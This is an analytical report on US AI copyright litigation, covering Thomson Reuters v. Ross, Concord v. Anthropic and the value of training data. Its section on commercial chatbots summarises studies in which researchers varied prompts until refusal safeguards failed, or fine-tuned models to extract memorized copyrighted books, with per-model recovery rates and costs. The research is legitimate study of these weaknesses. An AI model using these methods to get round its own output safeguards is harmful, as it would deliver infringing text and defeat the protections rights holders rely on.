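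That brief observation does identify a difference. A plagiarism detector doesn't compete with a student's essay for readers, whereas Ross sought the same subscribers as Westlaw. Sag's criticism is stronger if one compares Ross's engine with the headnotes instead of with Westlaw as a whole, because a headnote states a rule of law in an editor's words and Ross's product never did that.

### What the appeals court held

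Bibas allowed Ross to appeal two questions to the Third Circuit before trial: whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair. He stayed the rest of the case because the answers "would change the shape of trial", as Sterne Kessler's *First Federal Ruling Rejects Fair Use Defense for AI Training Data* reports.

Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a three-judge panel, answered both questions in favor of Thomson Reuters. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the panel held that the headnotes were original because an editor has to choose which legal issue to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to describe the point concisely. Those choices showed the minimal "creative spark" that copyright requires.

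This part of the decision drew an immediate objection. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contends that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there are so few ways to state an idea that owning the words would amount to owning the idea. This matters for headnotes because a rule of law often has few accurate phrasings, and nobody is supposed to own the law. A novelist suing an AI developer will rarely face this objection, since there are many ways to write a thriller.

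On the first fair use factor, Ross pointed out that it had used the headnotes only behind the scenes. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training was an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But Ross had trained the program for its research platform, which answered legal research questions, as Westlaw does. She called the use "minimally transformative at best".

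She also set out the evidence of competition, which Ross did not dispute. Ross's advertisements compared its platform directly with Westlaw, and its prices were "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped the platform would serve as a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms switched. At the hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the session on whether Ross had built a market substitute and whether its use was transformative.

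Ross had argued that the court should consider the market for headnotes, not the market for research platforms. Lawyers don't buy headnotes on their own, so by that definition Ross had no sales to take. Thomson Reuters's supporters replied that the company makes money from headnotes by selling them as part of Westlaw. Under the statute, courts consider the market for "the copyrighted work", and Thomson Reuters has registered its copyright in Westlaw and its content, including the headnotes. Ross's definition would oddly let a rival copy any component that a publisher sells only as part of a larger service. The drawback of Thomson Reuters's definition is that the owner of a small copied part can count harm to the whole service.

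### Did the headnotes cost Westlaw its customers?

The advertisements and the departing law firms prove that Ross competed with Westlaw, but they are weaker evidence that the copying caused Westlaw to lose customers. A firm may have switched because it liked asking questions in plain language, which was the idea of Ross's founders, not Thomson Reuters's.

The court's choice of comparison therefore matters as much here as it does for Bartz's novel. If Ross had never existed, Westlaw would have kept those firms. If Ross had existed but LegalEase's drafters had read the opinions and written every question themselves, Ross might have launched later or spent more, and still won most of the same firms. The harm from the copying would then come from the head start that the headnotes gave Ross. Nobody has measured that head start, and the evidence on its size is mixed. The 2,243 headnotes are a tiny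 part of Westlaw, but the drafters used headnotes because they saved work.

Ross has the burden of filling this gap. Under *Harper & Row*, once the owner has established a causal connection between the infringement and the loss, the infringer must show that the loss would have happened anyway. Ross could have tried to show this by training a second version of its engine on questions not derived from Westlaw and comparing the results. A developer of a large language model could in principle run the same test, though at far greater expense.

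Westlaw's loss of customers to Ross was not direct substitution, because Ross did not give those customers Westlaw's text. The loss was closer to market dilution, though Chhabria described dilution as a flood of new books, and Ross offered a single service to Westlaw's subscribers.

An earlier decision by the same court shows that it mattered little whether users could see the copied text. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes, and it republished technical standards that lawmakers had incorporated into those codes. The standards belong to ASTM, a standards organization. In April 2026 the Third Circuit held that UpCodes had probably made fair use of them, despite copying them word for word and displaying everything it copied, because its purpose was to tell people what the law is. Ross relied heavily on that ruling at the hearing but still lost, even though it displayed none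 of the text it had copied. As Sterne Kessler pointed out, ASTM had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market, whereas Thomson Reuters could name a competitor that had advertised against it and won its customers.

### Competition with Westlaw or a market for training data?

Thomson Reuters (2025) argued in its appeals court brief that Ross had created a substitute for Westlaw, had harmed a market for training material, and had inhibited licensing markets for Westlaw content. It matters which of these harms the court accepted, because only a rival product can substitute for Westlaw, while a lost market for training data could count against any developer that trains without paying, even if its product competes with nobody.

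In the Third Circuit's summary of its holding, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's use was unfair because Ross aspired to be "a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". She did not mention licenses or training data in the summary. Some accounts nevertheless present the decision as a ruling about licensing. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) states that the court ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging.

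The summary may omit some of the panel's grounds, so it doesn't establish that the panel rejected Bibas's second market. It shows only that the court could state its result without that market. Lawyers who want to cite the appeals court for a general duty to license training data need a passage from that court stating the duty. Bibas's 2025 opinion relied on a market for training data, but it is only a trial judge's ruling.

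*Ross* is also an awkward case for a theory of lost license fees. Ross had asked for a license, but Thomson Reuters refused because it did not want to supply a competitor, so the copying did not deprive it of a fee it would otherwise have collected from Ross. Thomson Reuters stood to lose the exclusive use of its headnotes, which it was already using to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus.

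### Does the ruling reach Claude and ChatGPT?

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI suits. Kevin Madigan (2026) reads the ruling broadly in a Copyright Alliance post, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

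The treatment of the first factor should worry developers most. Developers and the Trump administration want courts to judge training as an internal use, separate from whatever the product later does. Montgomery-Reeves instead considered the platform that the training served. If other courts do the same, a developer can't win the first factor just by pointing out that no human reads the training copies. Mondaq noted that many of Bibas's findings in his 2025 decision don't depend on whether the AI was generative. Bibas decided the second factor for Ross because headnotes show little creativity. Authors start from a better position on that factor than Thomson Reuters did, since a novel shows a great deal of creativity.

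The case for a narrow reading rests on the same comparison of purposes. Ross's only product had a single function, which was the same as Westlaw's. An author who says that Llama serves "a highly similar purpose" to her memoir has to ignore most of its uses, which include editing emails and writing code. *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* (Hughes, 2025) reports that even Thomson Reuters told the appeals court that its dispute differed from others involving AI training.

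Ross's engine was not generative, and that difference could help either side in a case about a generative model. A generative model produces new text, which supports an argument that the training served a new purpose. But the new text may compete with the originals, and the model may also reproduce passages from them, which Ross's engine could not do with the headnotes.

The narrow reading is the better one for general-purpose models, but it protects developers less than it first appears to. A company might train a chatbot on Westlaw's headnotes and sell it to law firms as a research assistant that writes its own case summaries. It would be in a worse position than Ross because those summaries would serve the same purpose as the headnotes.

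Market harm is harder to judge when a general model replaces a specialized product that it wasn't designed to replace. If a law firm cancels Westlaw because Claude answers its research questions well enough, Thomson Reuters loses a subscription, as it did to Ross. But Anthropic did not build Claude as a substitute for Westlaw, and legal research is one of its thousands of uses. *Ross* doesn't settle whether a court should consider that use alone or the model as a whole, because Ross's product had no other uses.

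Federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must now follow the decision. Judges in California, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta, and in New York, where the OpenAI litigation is under way, may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. Thomson Reuters did not oppose Ross's October 7 request to extend the filing deadline to November 3, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross argued in its petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question." If a majority of the court's active judges agreed to rehear the case, that would ordinarily vacate the panel's ruling. If they refuse, Ross has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

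## Do models reproduce works closely enough to replace them?

Ross's customers never saw Westlaw's headnotes, but a chatbot's output sometimes matches a work in its training data closely enough to raise the question of whether it could directly replace that work. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege such substitution, and those in *Kadrey* had evidence only of short snippets. Researchers have since recovered much longer passages from commercial models, and a group of music publishers has sued over lyrics that Claude produced.

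A copyright owner who claims direct substitution has to show more than memorization. A model may contain a novel that no customer ever sees, and a customer who sees several pages may still buy the book or may never have meant to buy it. There is good evidence on whether models contain copies of works, less on whether ordinary users receive those copies, and almost none on whether anybody uses them instead of paying.

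### Why models memorize some texts and not others

Training on a passage once usually leaves little trace in a model's weights. A passage that appears on thousands of web pages causes thousands of adjustments in the same direction, and the model may become able to reproduce it word for word.

Models memorize famous books more easily, probably because people often copy and quote them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 copyrighted books and found a correlation of 0.70 between the number of ratings a book had on the website Goodreads and the share of its text that models reproduced.

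A model can even memorize parts of a book that its developer never used, if those parts are repeated often enough elsewhere. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025, revised July 2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It could still complete four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations that the book includes, such as lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

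Larger models generally memorize more. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 memorized most of Coates's book, while the 8-billion-weight version memorized only small parts. Models of similar size can also memorize very different amounts of the same book. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist*, in short passages, from the larger Llama model, but only 4% and 6% from models of similar size by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicate documents from the training data.

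### The odds of reproducing a passage

A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability that it reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated from all the text before it:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%. For a passage of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, the chance of reproducing it exactly is 0.9⁵⁰, which is roughly 0.5%, or one attempt in 200. For 100 tokens it is about 0.0027%, or one attempt in 38,000. For a page of 400 tokens it is less than one in a quintillion. A model that reproduces a long passage must therefore have given nearly every token a probability close to 100%, which almost never happens unless it has memorized the text.

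Cooper and colleagues tested for memorization of books from Books3. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

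To check that this threshold did not catch lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. In the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion.

The main experiment covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose published weights let anybody run them. The researchers picked half the books at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Across random passages from Books3, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had memorized about 0.6%.

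Some books were far from that average. The same model had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. For 43% of the *Harry Potter* book, the model had at least a one-in-two chance of continuing the text exactly. The researchers could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* from any model. Its author, Richard Kadrey, is the first named plaintiff in the suit against Meta.

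These figures describe short passages, and a reader would need half the book as prompts to get the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate *Harry Potter* from only the first few words of the first chapter. They set the Llama model to search for the most probable continuation instead of picking tokens at random. It produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

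It is hard to deny that the weights of some models contain copies of some books. Cooper and colleagues argue that such a model may legally be a derivative work of the book, so each download of Llama could count as distributing *Harry Potter*. US courts have not been receptive to the idea that models are derivative works, but a German court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorized text inside a model can infringe. The results also make it harder for authors to bring a class action over memorization, because class members must share common questions, and whether a model contains a copy differs from book to book.

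### What researchers recovered from commercial chatbots

The open-weight models in that study continue whatever text they receive. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, and two studies from 2026 tested how well the safeguards work.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers varied the request until the safeguards failed. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

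| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Follow-up requests | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. The book in the table is also unusually well known, and most of the researchers' attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. But even a small share can be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue.

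Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand plot summaries into prose. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and developers sell it as a service, for instance to companies that make writing assistants. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave the models summaries of passages from other authors' books. The models produced text from books by more than 30 of those authors, in some cases covering 85% to 90% of a book, with single runs of more than 460 words.

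Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels could not have taught the models the text of other authors' books. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories yielded hardly any long passages. Liu and colleagues concluded that the other authors' text was already in the models' weights and that fine-tuning made it accessible.

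The figure of 85% to 90% pools every match of five or more words from 100 attempts at each passage, so it doesn't mean that a model produced a readable book. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words, and less than 6% was in runs of more than 50. Only somebody who already had the original could put those fragments in order. There were exceptions, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where the longer runs covered 69% of the book.

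Before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, it never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 books when given the same summaries. This is the most relevant result for an ordinary customer. In the brief he prepared for the OpenAI litigation, Sag argues that courts should judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. By that standard, text that researchers got by defeating safeguards is weak evidence about Claude's normal use. The results from Gemini and Grok are more of a problem for developers, although most people don't ask a chatbot for the next page dozens of times.

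### What output filters change

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter answers before the user sees them. Neither safeguard removes the text from the model's weights. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta published, one from before its chatbot training and one from after. They recovered up to 92% of a book from the earlier version, by their generous measure, and 10% to 25% from the chatbot. After they fine-tuned the chatbot, the share rose to 50% to 80%.

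Filters therefore don't affect whether a model contains a copy, but they can greatly reduce how often users receive one. Anthropic's filters helped it in *Bartz* for this reason, even though Judge Alsup assumed that Claude had memorized the books.

A developer can filter only its own service. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers without Meta's filters. Filters may also require the developer to keep more copies of the books. When Gemini's filter blocked a passage, it returned an empty answer that named the book, from which Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps the text of these books for comparison.

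The Google Books case is a precedent for weighing such safeguards. The writers who sued feared that hackers would steal the scanned books, but the court found Google's security impressive and the fear hypothetical. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that extraction makes the fear more concrete. They write that the developer's position on the fourth factor could be undermined if users can get substantial parts of a book with little effort.

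The argument is strong against a developer that knows of a simple way to get whole books out of its product and does not block it, but weaker when someone has to fine-tune a model and write a summary of every passage first. Cooper and colleagues similarly think the case against the developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text, and that a user who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get it should bear some of the responsibility.

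### Would anybody read a novel this way?

None of these studies observed readers, so they cannot show whether anyone has used a chatbot instead of buying a book. The costs suggest that few people would. Getting *Harry Potter* from Claude took 480 follow-up requests and about $120, several times the price of a paperback. Gemini was much cheaper, but almost a quarter of the book was missing or inaccurate. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use models this way because there are easier ways to pirate a book.

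A court doesn't need proof of past lost sales, but it needs some reason to expect that readers would accept a model's output in place of the original work. So far, there is little evidence that they would for full-length novels.

A model is more likely to reproduce a short work in full than a long one. Suppose it gives each correct token a probability of 99%. It would reproduce a 300-token lyric in about 5% of attempts, but its chance of reproducing a 100,000-token novel would be less than 1 in 10^400. A user can also get a whole lyric, poem or recipe in one answer rather than through hundreds of requests.

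### The music publishers' case

Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over lyrics to songs by artists such as Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). The case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, now covers 499 songs. Judge Eumi Lee is hearing it in San Jose, in the same federal district where Alsup and Chhabria ruled.

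Reproducing lyrics is harder to defend than reproducing novels. A song's words fit into a single answer, and many websites repeat them, which makes memorization more likely. People also routinely ask for lyrics by title. Most importantly, lyrics websites and streaming services already pay publishers for permission to display the words, so a chatbot that displays them does the same job without paying. Publishers can therefore claim a loss in an existing market, without relying on a new one for training data. Each display may be worth very little, but a popular chatbot could produce many.

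The publishers asked for summary judgment in March 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they say that Anthropic trained Claude on all 499 lyrics and that Claude, when asked, supplied the lyrics, distorted versions of them, and new AI-written substitutes. They argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* differ because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content", and contend that the company added safeguards against such output only after they sued.

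Only the first two kinds of output are relevant to direct substitution. A person who receives the actual lyrics of a song has no reason to look them up on a licensed site, and a version with a few errors may serve nearly as well. A new lyric that copies no protected text might compete with the song, but that would be market dilution.

Anthropic filed its own motion in April. It argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Anthropic also says it has long had safeguards against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them.

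The point about the publishers' agents is fair as far as market harm goes. An investigator who asks Claude for a lyric and gets it proves that Claude could supply the lyric to others, but the request cost the publisher nothing. The publishers' case would be much stronger with records of ordinary customers receiving the same text. Anthropic says that "many" of the outputs came from the publishers' side, so it is unclear how many came from other users.

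The argument that the user, rather than the developer, causes the copying is less persuasive for simple requests. Anthropic (2024) made a version of it when opposing a preliminary injunction, arguing that the publishers themselves had engaged in the "volitional conduct" behind the outputs. Direct infringement requires somebody to cause the copying, and courts have sometimes excused the owner of a machine that copies only at its users' direction. But a photocopier contains no songs, so its user has to supply the sheet music, whereas a user who types only a song's title into Claude supplies none of the lyrics.

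The issue matters because, if Judge Lee decides that the users are the direct infringers, the publishers may have no claim left against Anthropic for the outputs themselves. In October 2025, Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reported that the court had let the publishers pursue claims of secondary infringement, which would make Anthropic liable for its users' infringement. Anthropic says the publishers dropped those claims the night before it filed its motion.

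The publishers could still use the outputs as evidence that the training was unfair. In their August reply, they argued that the lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Anthropic answered in September that it had collected lyrics only as a byproduct of gathering public web text. The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic needed the lyrics.

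*Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed a week after Anthropic's motion, would close off this route as well. It treats allegedly infringing outputs as separate uses under *Warhol*, so an infringing output would not make the training unfair. If Lee accepted both that argument and Anthropic's position on who infringes, the publishers could pursue only individual users over the lyrics that Claude displayed. That result would be hard to reconcile with the fourth factor, because supplying lyrics is a foreseeable effect of training a chatbot on them and releasing it without adequate filters.

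Safeguards can limit this harm in the future. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Anthropic agreed to a partial injunction on lyric safeguards around the end of 2024. If the safeguards work, they weaken the claim that Claude is replacing licensed lyrics services now, but they don't excuse lyrics that Claude supplied earlier.

Lee heard the motions at an all-day hearing on October 21, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she appeared open to Anthropic's defense of the training and said that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. At a second hearing on October 30, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her questions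 suggest that she may treat exact lyrics differently from mash-ups, but judges' remarks at hearings don't reliably predict their rulings.

Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on November 4 a federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and Amodei over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. That lawsuit is separate from the one over the 499 songs, in which Lee had issued no publicly reported ruling on the fair use motions by early December 2026.

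## How much do copyrighted works add to a model?

Anthropic and the music publishers also disagree about whether Claude needed the lyrics in its training data, and authors and developers have the same dispute about books. The answer limits what a license is worth, because a developer has no reason to pay more for a text than the text adds to its product. It also bears on causation, since the copying did not cause the competition from a model's thrillers if the model would have written them just as well without training on *The Lost Night* or any other disputed book.

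In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that a court should compare the actual market with one in which developers still built language models but did not train them on copyrighted books. He thought that a model trained only on public-domain books would "presumably" lag well behind, but the plaintiffs gave him no evidence of this. Meta itself came close to making that point when it justified copying whole books by saying that models improve with more good text. Chhabria accepted this argument under the third factor but noted that it counted against Meta under the fourth, because a model trained on books is more likely to be able to write competing ones.

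### One author or all of them

A researcher can measure the value of one work by removing it from the training data, retraining the model and seeing how much worse the model gets. For a class of works, such as all novels still in copyright, she has to remove the whole class at once. The class can be worth far more than the sum of its members' separate values, because when only one work is missing, the model can learn much the same things from the others.

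Suppose a model is worth 100 if its developer trains it on works by at least two of three authors, and nothing otherwise. A developer that has all three can drop any one and still have a model worth 100. Each author's individual contribution is therefore zero, even though dropping all three would lose the entire 100.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 100 among the authors. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average increase in value when they join. The second author to join raises the value from 0 to 100, and the first and third add nothing. Each author comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 2/6 × 100, or about 33.

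An author who negotiates alone with a developer that already has the other two authors' works can't expect any payment. If all three authors negotiate together, they can ask for up to 100. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a sum fairly, and it does not predict the result of either negotiation.

Calculating it exactly is also impractical for real training data. The works of three authors can be combined into eight possible training sets, and those of twenty into more than a million, each needing its own training run. Researchers use approximations instead, but *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem of crediting training data as "still largely unsolved". One obstacle is that commercial developers don't disclose what they trained on.

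### What is one book worth?

An expert witness for Meta in *Kadrey* estimated that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) by less than 0.06%. The expert called this "a meaningless change no different from noise", according to a *Vanity Fair* article that the computer scientist Nick Vincent discussed in April 2025.

The estimate is plausible, since a 100,000-word novel makes up about one part in eight million of a trillion-token training set. But a change too small to distinguish from noise may still be real. Scores can differ slightly between training runs for reasons unrelated to any one book, so a benchmark can't detect very small gains. If each of 200,000 books improved a model by 0.0001%, and the gains simply added up, the books together would improve it by 20%, even though a test of any single book would show no measurable gain.

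Vincent objects mainly to using a single book as the unit. He argues that the 0.06% figure is relevant only if every author would bargain alone, and that no purely technical method can determine the right group size. He would measure the value of whole industries, companies or interest groups.

Fair use law gives a further reason to look at groups of books. The fourth factor, market harm, considers the effect of widespread conduct of the same kind, and Meta copied whole libraries of books. The effect of removing one book from the training data is little evidence of the effect of copying on that scale.

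In experiments that came to light through *Kadrey*, Meta's researchers tested the effect of books as a class by replacing part of Llama's training data with books from Library Genesis and retraining the model. According to Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), adding science, technology and fiction books improved the results on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5%, while adding only fiction improved them by 6%. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, the gains reached 5.5%.

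These effects are large compared with 0.06%, and they help explain why one Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". But they don't show how much of the gain came from books still in copyright. Some of the gain may also come from knowledge that a developer could find elsewhere. For example, one BoolQ question is whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*, and a model could learn the answer from a fan encyclopedia as well as from Tolkien's text.

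### Pirated books and missing names

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested whether commercial models answer questions about a book more accurately if its full text was in Books3. They collected 12,916 books, about half of them from Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages containing a single name, hid the name and asked six models to supply it. In one passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the hidden name is "Grover".

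Jia and Nagaraj used books' year of publication to isolate the effect of Books3 on a model's score. Directly comparing books inside and outside Books3 could mislead, because pirates may prefer popular books, which models also know from reviews and quotations. Books3 contains many books from the 2010s, especially 2013 and 2014, and few from after 2020. If the year affects a model's score only by changing the odds that a book is in Books3, differences in scores between years are due to Books3.

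One study estimated that being in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 12%, and GPT-4o's by 2.3 points, compared with 11%. Relative to those averages, the gains are 21% to 23%, which are the figures people usually quote from the study. The larger Llama model, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 1.0 to 1.3 points, or 7% to 9%. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, showed no detectable gain.

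Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the test measures memorization, which the study wrongly presents as "performance". A model that remembers Grover's name isn't necessarily better at translating or summarizing. Sag is right, and Jia and Nagaraj concede that their test is narrow and that they have no evidence about book sales. Their assumption about publication years is also doubtful for the newest books. A book from 2022 has had less time than one from 2018 to collect reviews and quotations online, and some models may have finished training before it was published.

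The effect was larger for obscure books. A model can learn the names of a famous book's characters from what other people have written about it, but an obscure book has few such substitutes. This is the same redundancy as in the example of the three authors. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that owners of unusual material should have more bargaining power. That is convincing for a specialized medical handbook but less so for a forgotten novel, because few developers would pay much to know its minor characters.

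### Models trained without unlicensed text

The most direct way to find out what unlicensed text adds is to train a model without it. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under an open license, which lets anyone reuse and modify a work for any purpose. The 30 sources include government documents, patents, research papers, computer code, wikis, transcripts of YouTube videos and books published before 1929. They left out text written by other language models because it is unclear whether anyone can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

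"The Common Pile v0.1" first compares small models that differ only in their training data. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every benchmark. It also beat a model trained on the Pile, an older collection that originally included Books3, on all but two benchmarks. A model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model did best on tests of scientific and academic knowledge but significantly worse on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies or sports carry an open license.

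The researchers then trained a larger model, Comma v0.1, with 7 billion weights. After training on a trillion tokens, it outperformed models of the same size and training compute on more than half of the benchmarks, and by a wide margin on coding. These models included the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 1, which Meta had trained partly on Books3. A second version of Comma, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2.

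Pirated novels were therefore not necessary to reach roughly Llama 1's level on these tests. The novels may still have helped Llama, though. Comma came out more than two years later, and its developers prepared their data differently, so better preparation may have made up for the missing books.

Quantity is a bigger obstacle. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size as Comma, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most benchmarks. The researchers warn that they can't reliably compare models with such different budgets, but a developer that wanted 36 trillion tokens of openly licensed text would have to find far more than they did. Comma is also small, and its developers matched it against models from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about what a leading developer could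 do without unlicensed text in 2026.

A developer could instead leave out only the websites that opt out of crawling. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting change in a model's performance the "data compliance gap". A small gap would not settle the dispute over books, because an opt-out on a publisher's website doesn't remove a pirated novel from a shadow library.

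### What the benchmarks leave out

The Comma benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and coding, but not whether people would enjoy reading what the model writes. Enjoyable writing matters most to a novelist, and it was one reason Anthropic wanted books. One of Meta's experts said books are useful because they are "long but consistent", meaning they keep the same style and a coherent structure throughout. Chhabria cited evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at producing long texts, abilities that yes-or-no questions can't measure.

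Comma could therefore match Llama on school science and still write much worse thrillers. The books in the Common Pile are mostly old works and open-access textbooks, so the model had little modern commercial fiction to learn from. But a developer might be able to teach a model good style cheaply, with a few hundred licensed novels or, as Alsup thought possible, with prose from paid staff writers. Any comparison with a model trained without the disputed books has to account for what the developer would have used instead.

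A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with copyrighted novels and one without, and have each write thrillers. Readers would then choose which thrillers they prefer without knowing which model wrote them. The results would give a court some of the evidence it needs for a dilution claim, which requires that the copying made the competition stronger.

### Did Claude need the lyrics?

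In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Anthropic defended its use of lyrics partly by arguing that they "help Claude understand human language", according to PYMNTS. It also said that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers replied in August 2026 that, under *Warhol*, a company that doesn't need a work has no justification for copying it. They also argued, according to PayAuthors, that Claude's uses in coding and drug research have nothing to do with lyrics.

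Anthropic answered in September that a general-purpose model needed essentially all the text publicly available on the internet. The company said lyrics were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

Anthropic can say without contradiction that it needed the web as a whole but no particular lyric, just as the developer in the example needed authors but could do without any one of them. In *Bartz*, Alsup did not require the developer to show that it needed each text. Under such a requirement, a developer could justify using almost no texts, because it could do without nearly any single page.

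Song lyrics are recognizable, and many are on websites devoted to them, so a developer could probably exclude most of them and still train on the rest of the web. The most informative comparison is therefore between Claude and a version trained without any lyrics. If the two performed equally well, the publishers would have a strong argument that Anthropic could have left the lyrics out without losing much. If Claude wrote noticeably worse verse without them, Anthropic would have a better reason for the copying. But the publishers would then have evidence that their lyrics were worth paying for and made Claude a stronger competitor to songwriters.

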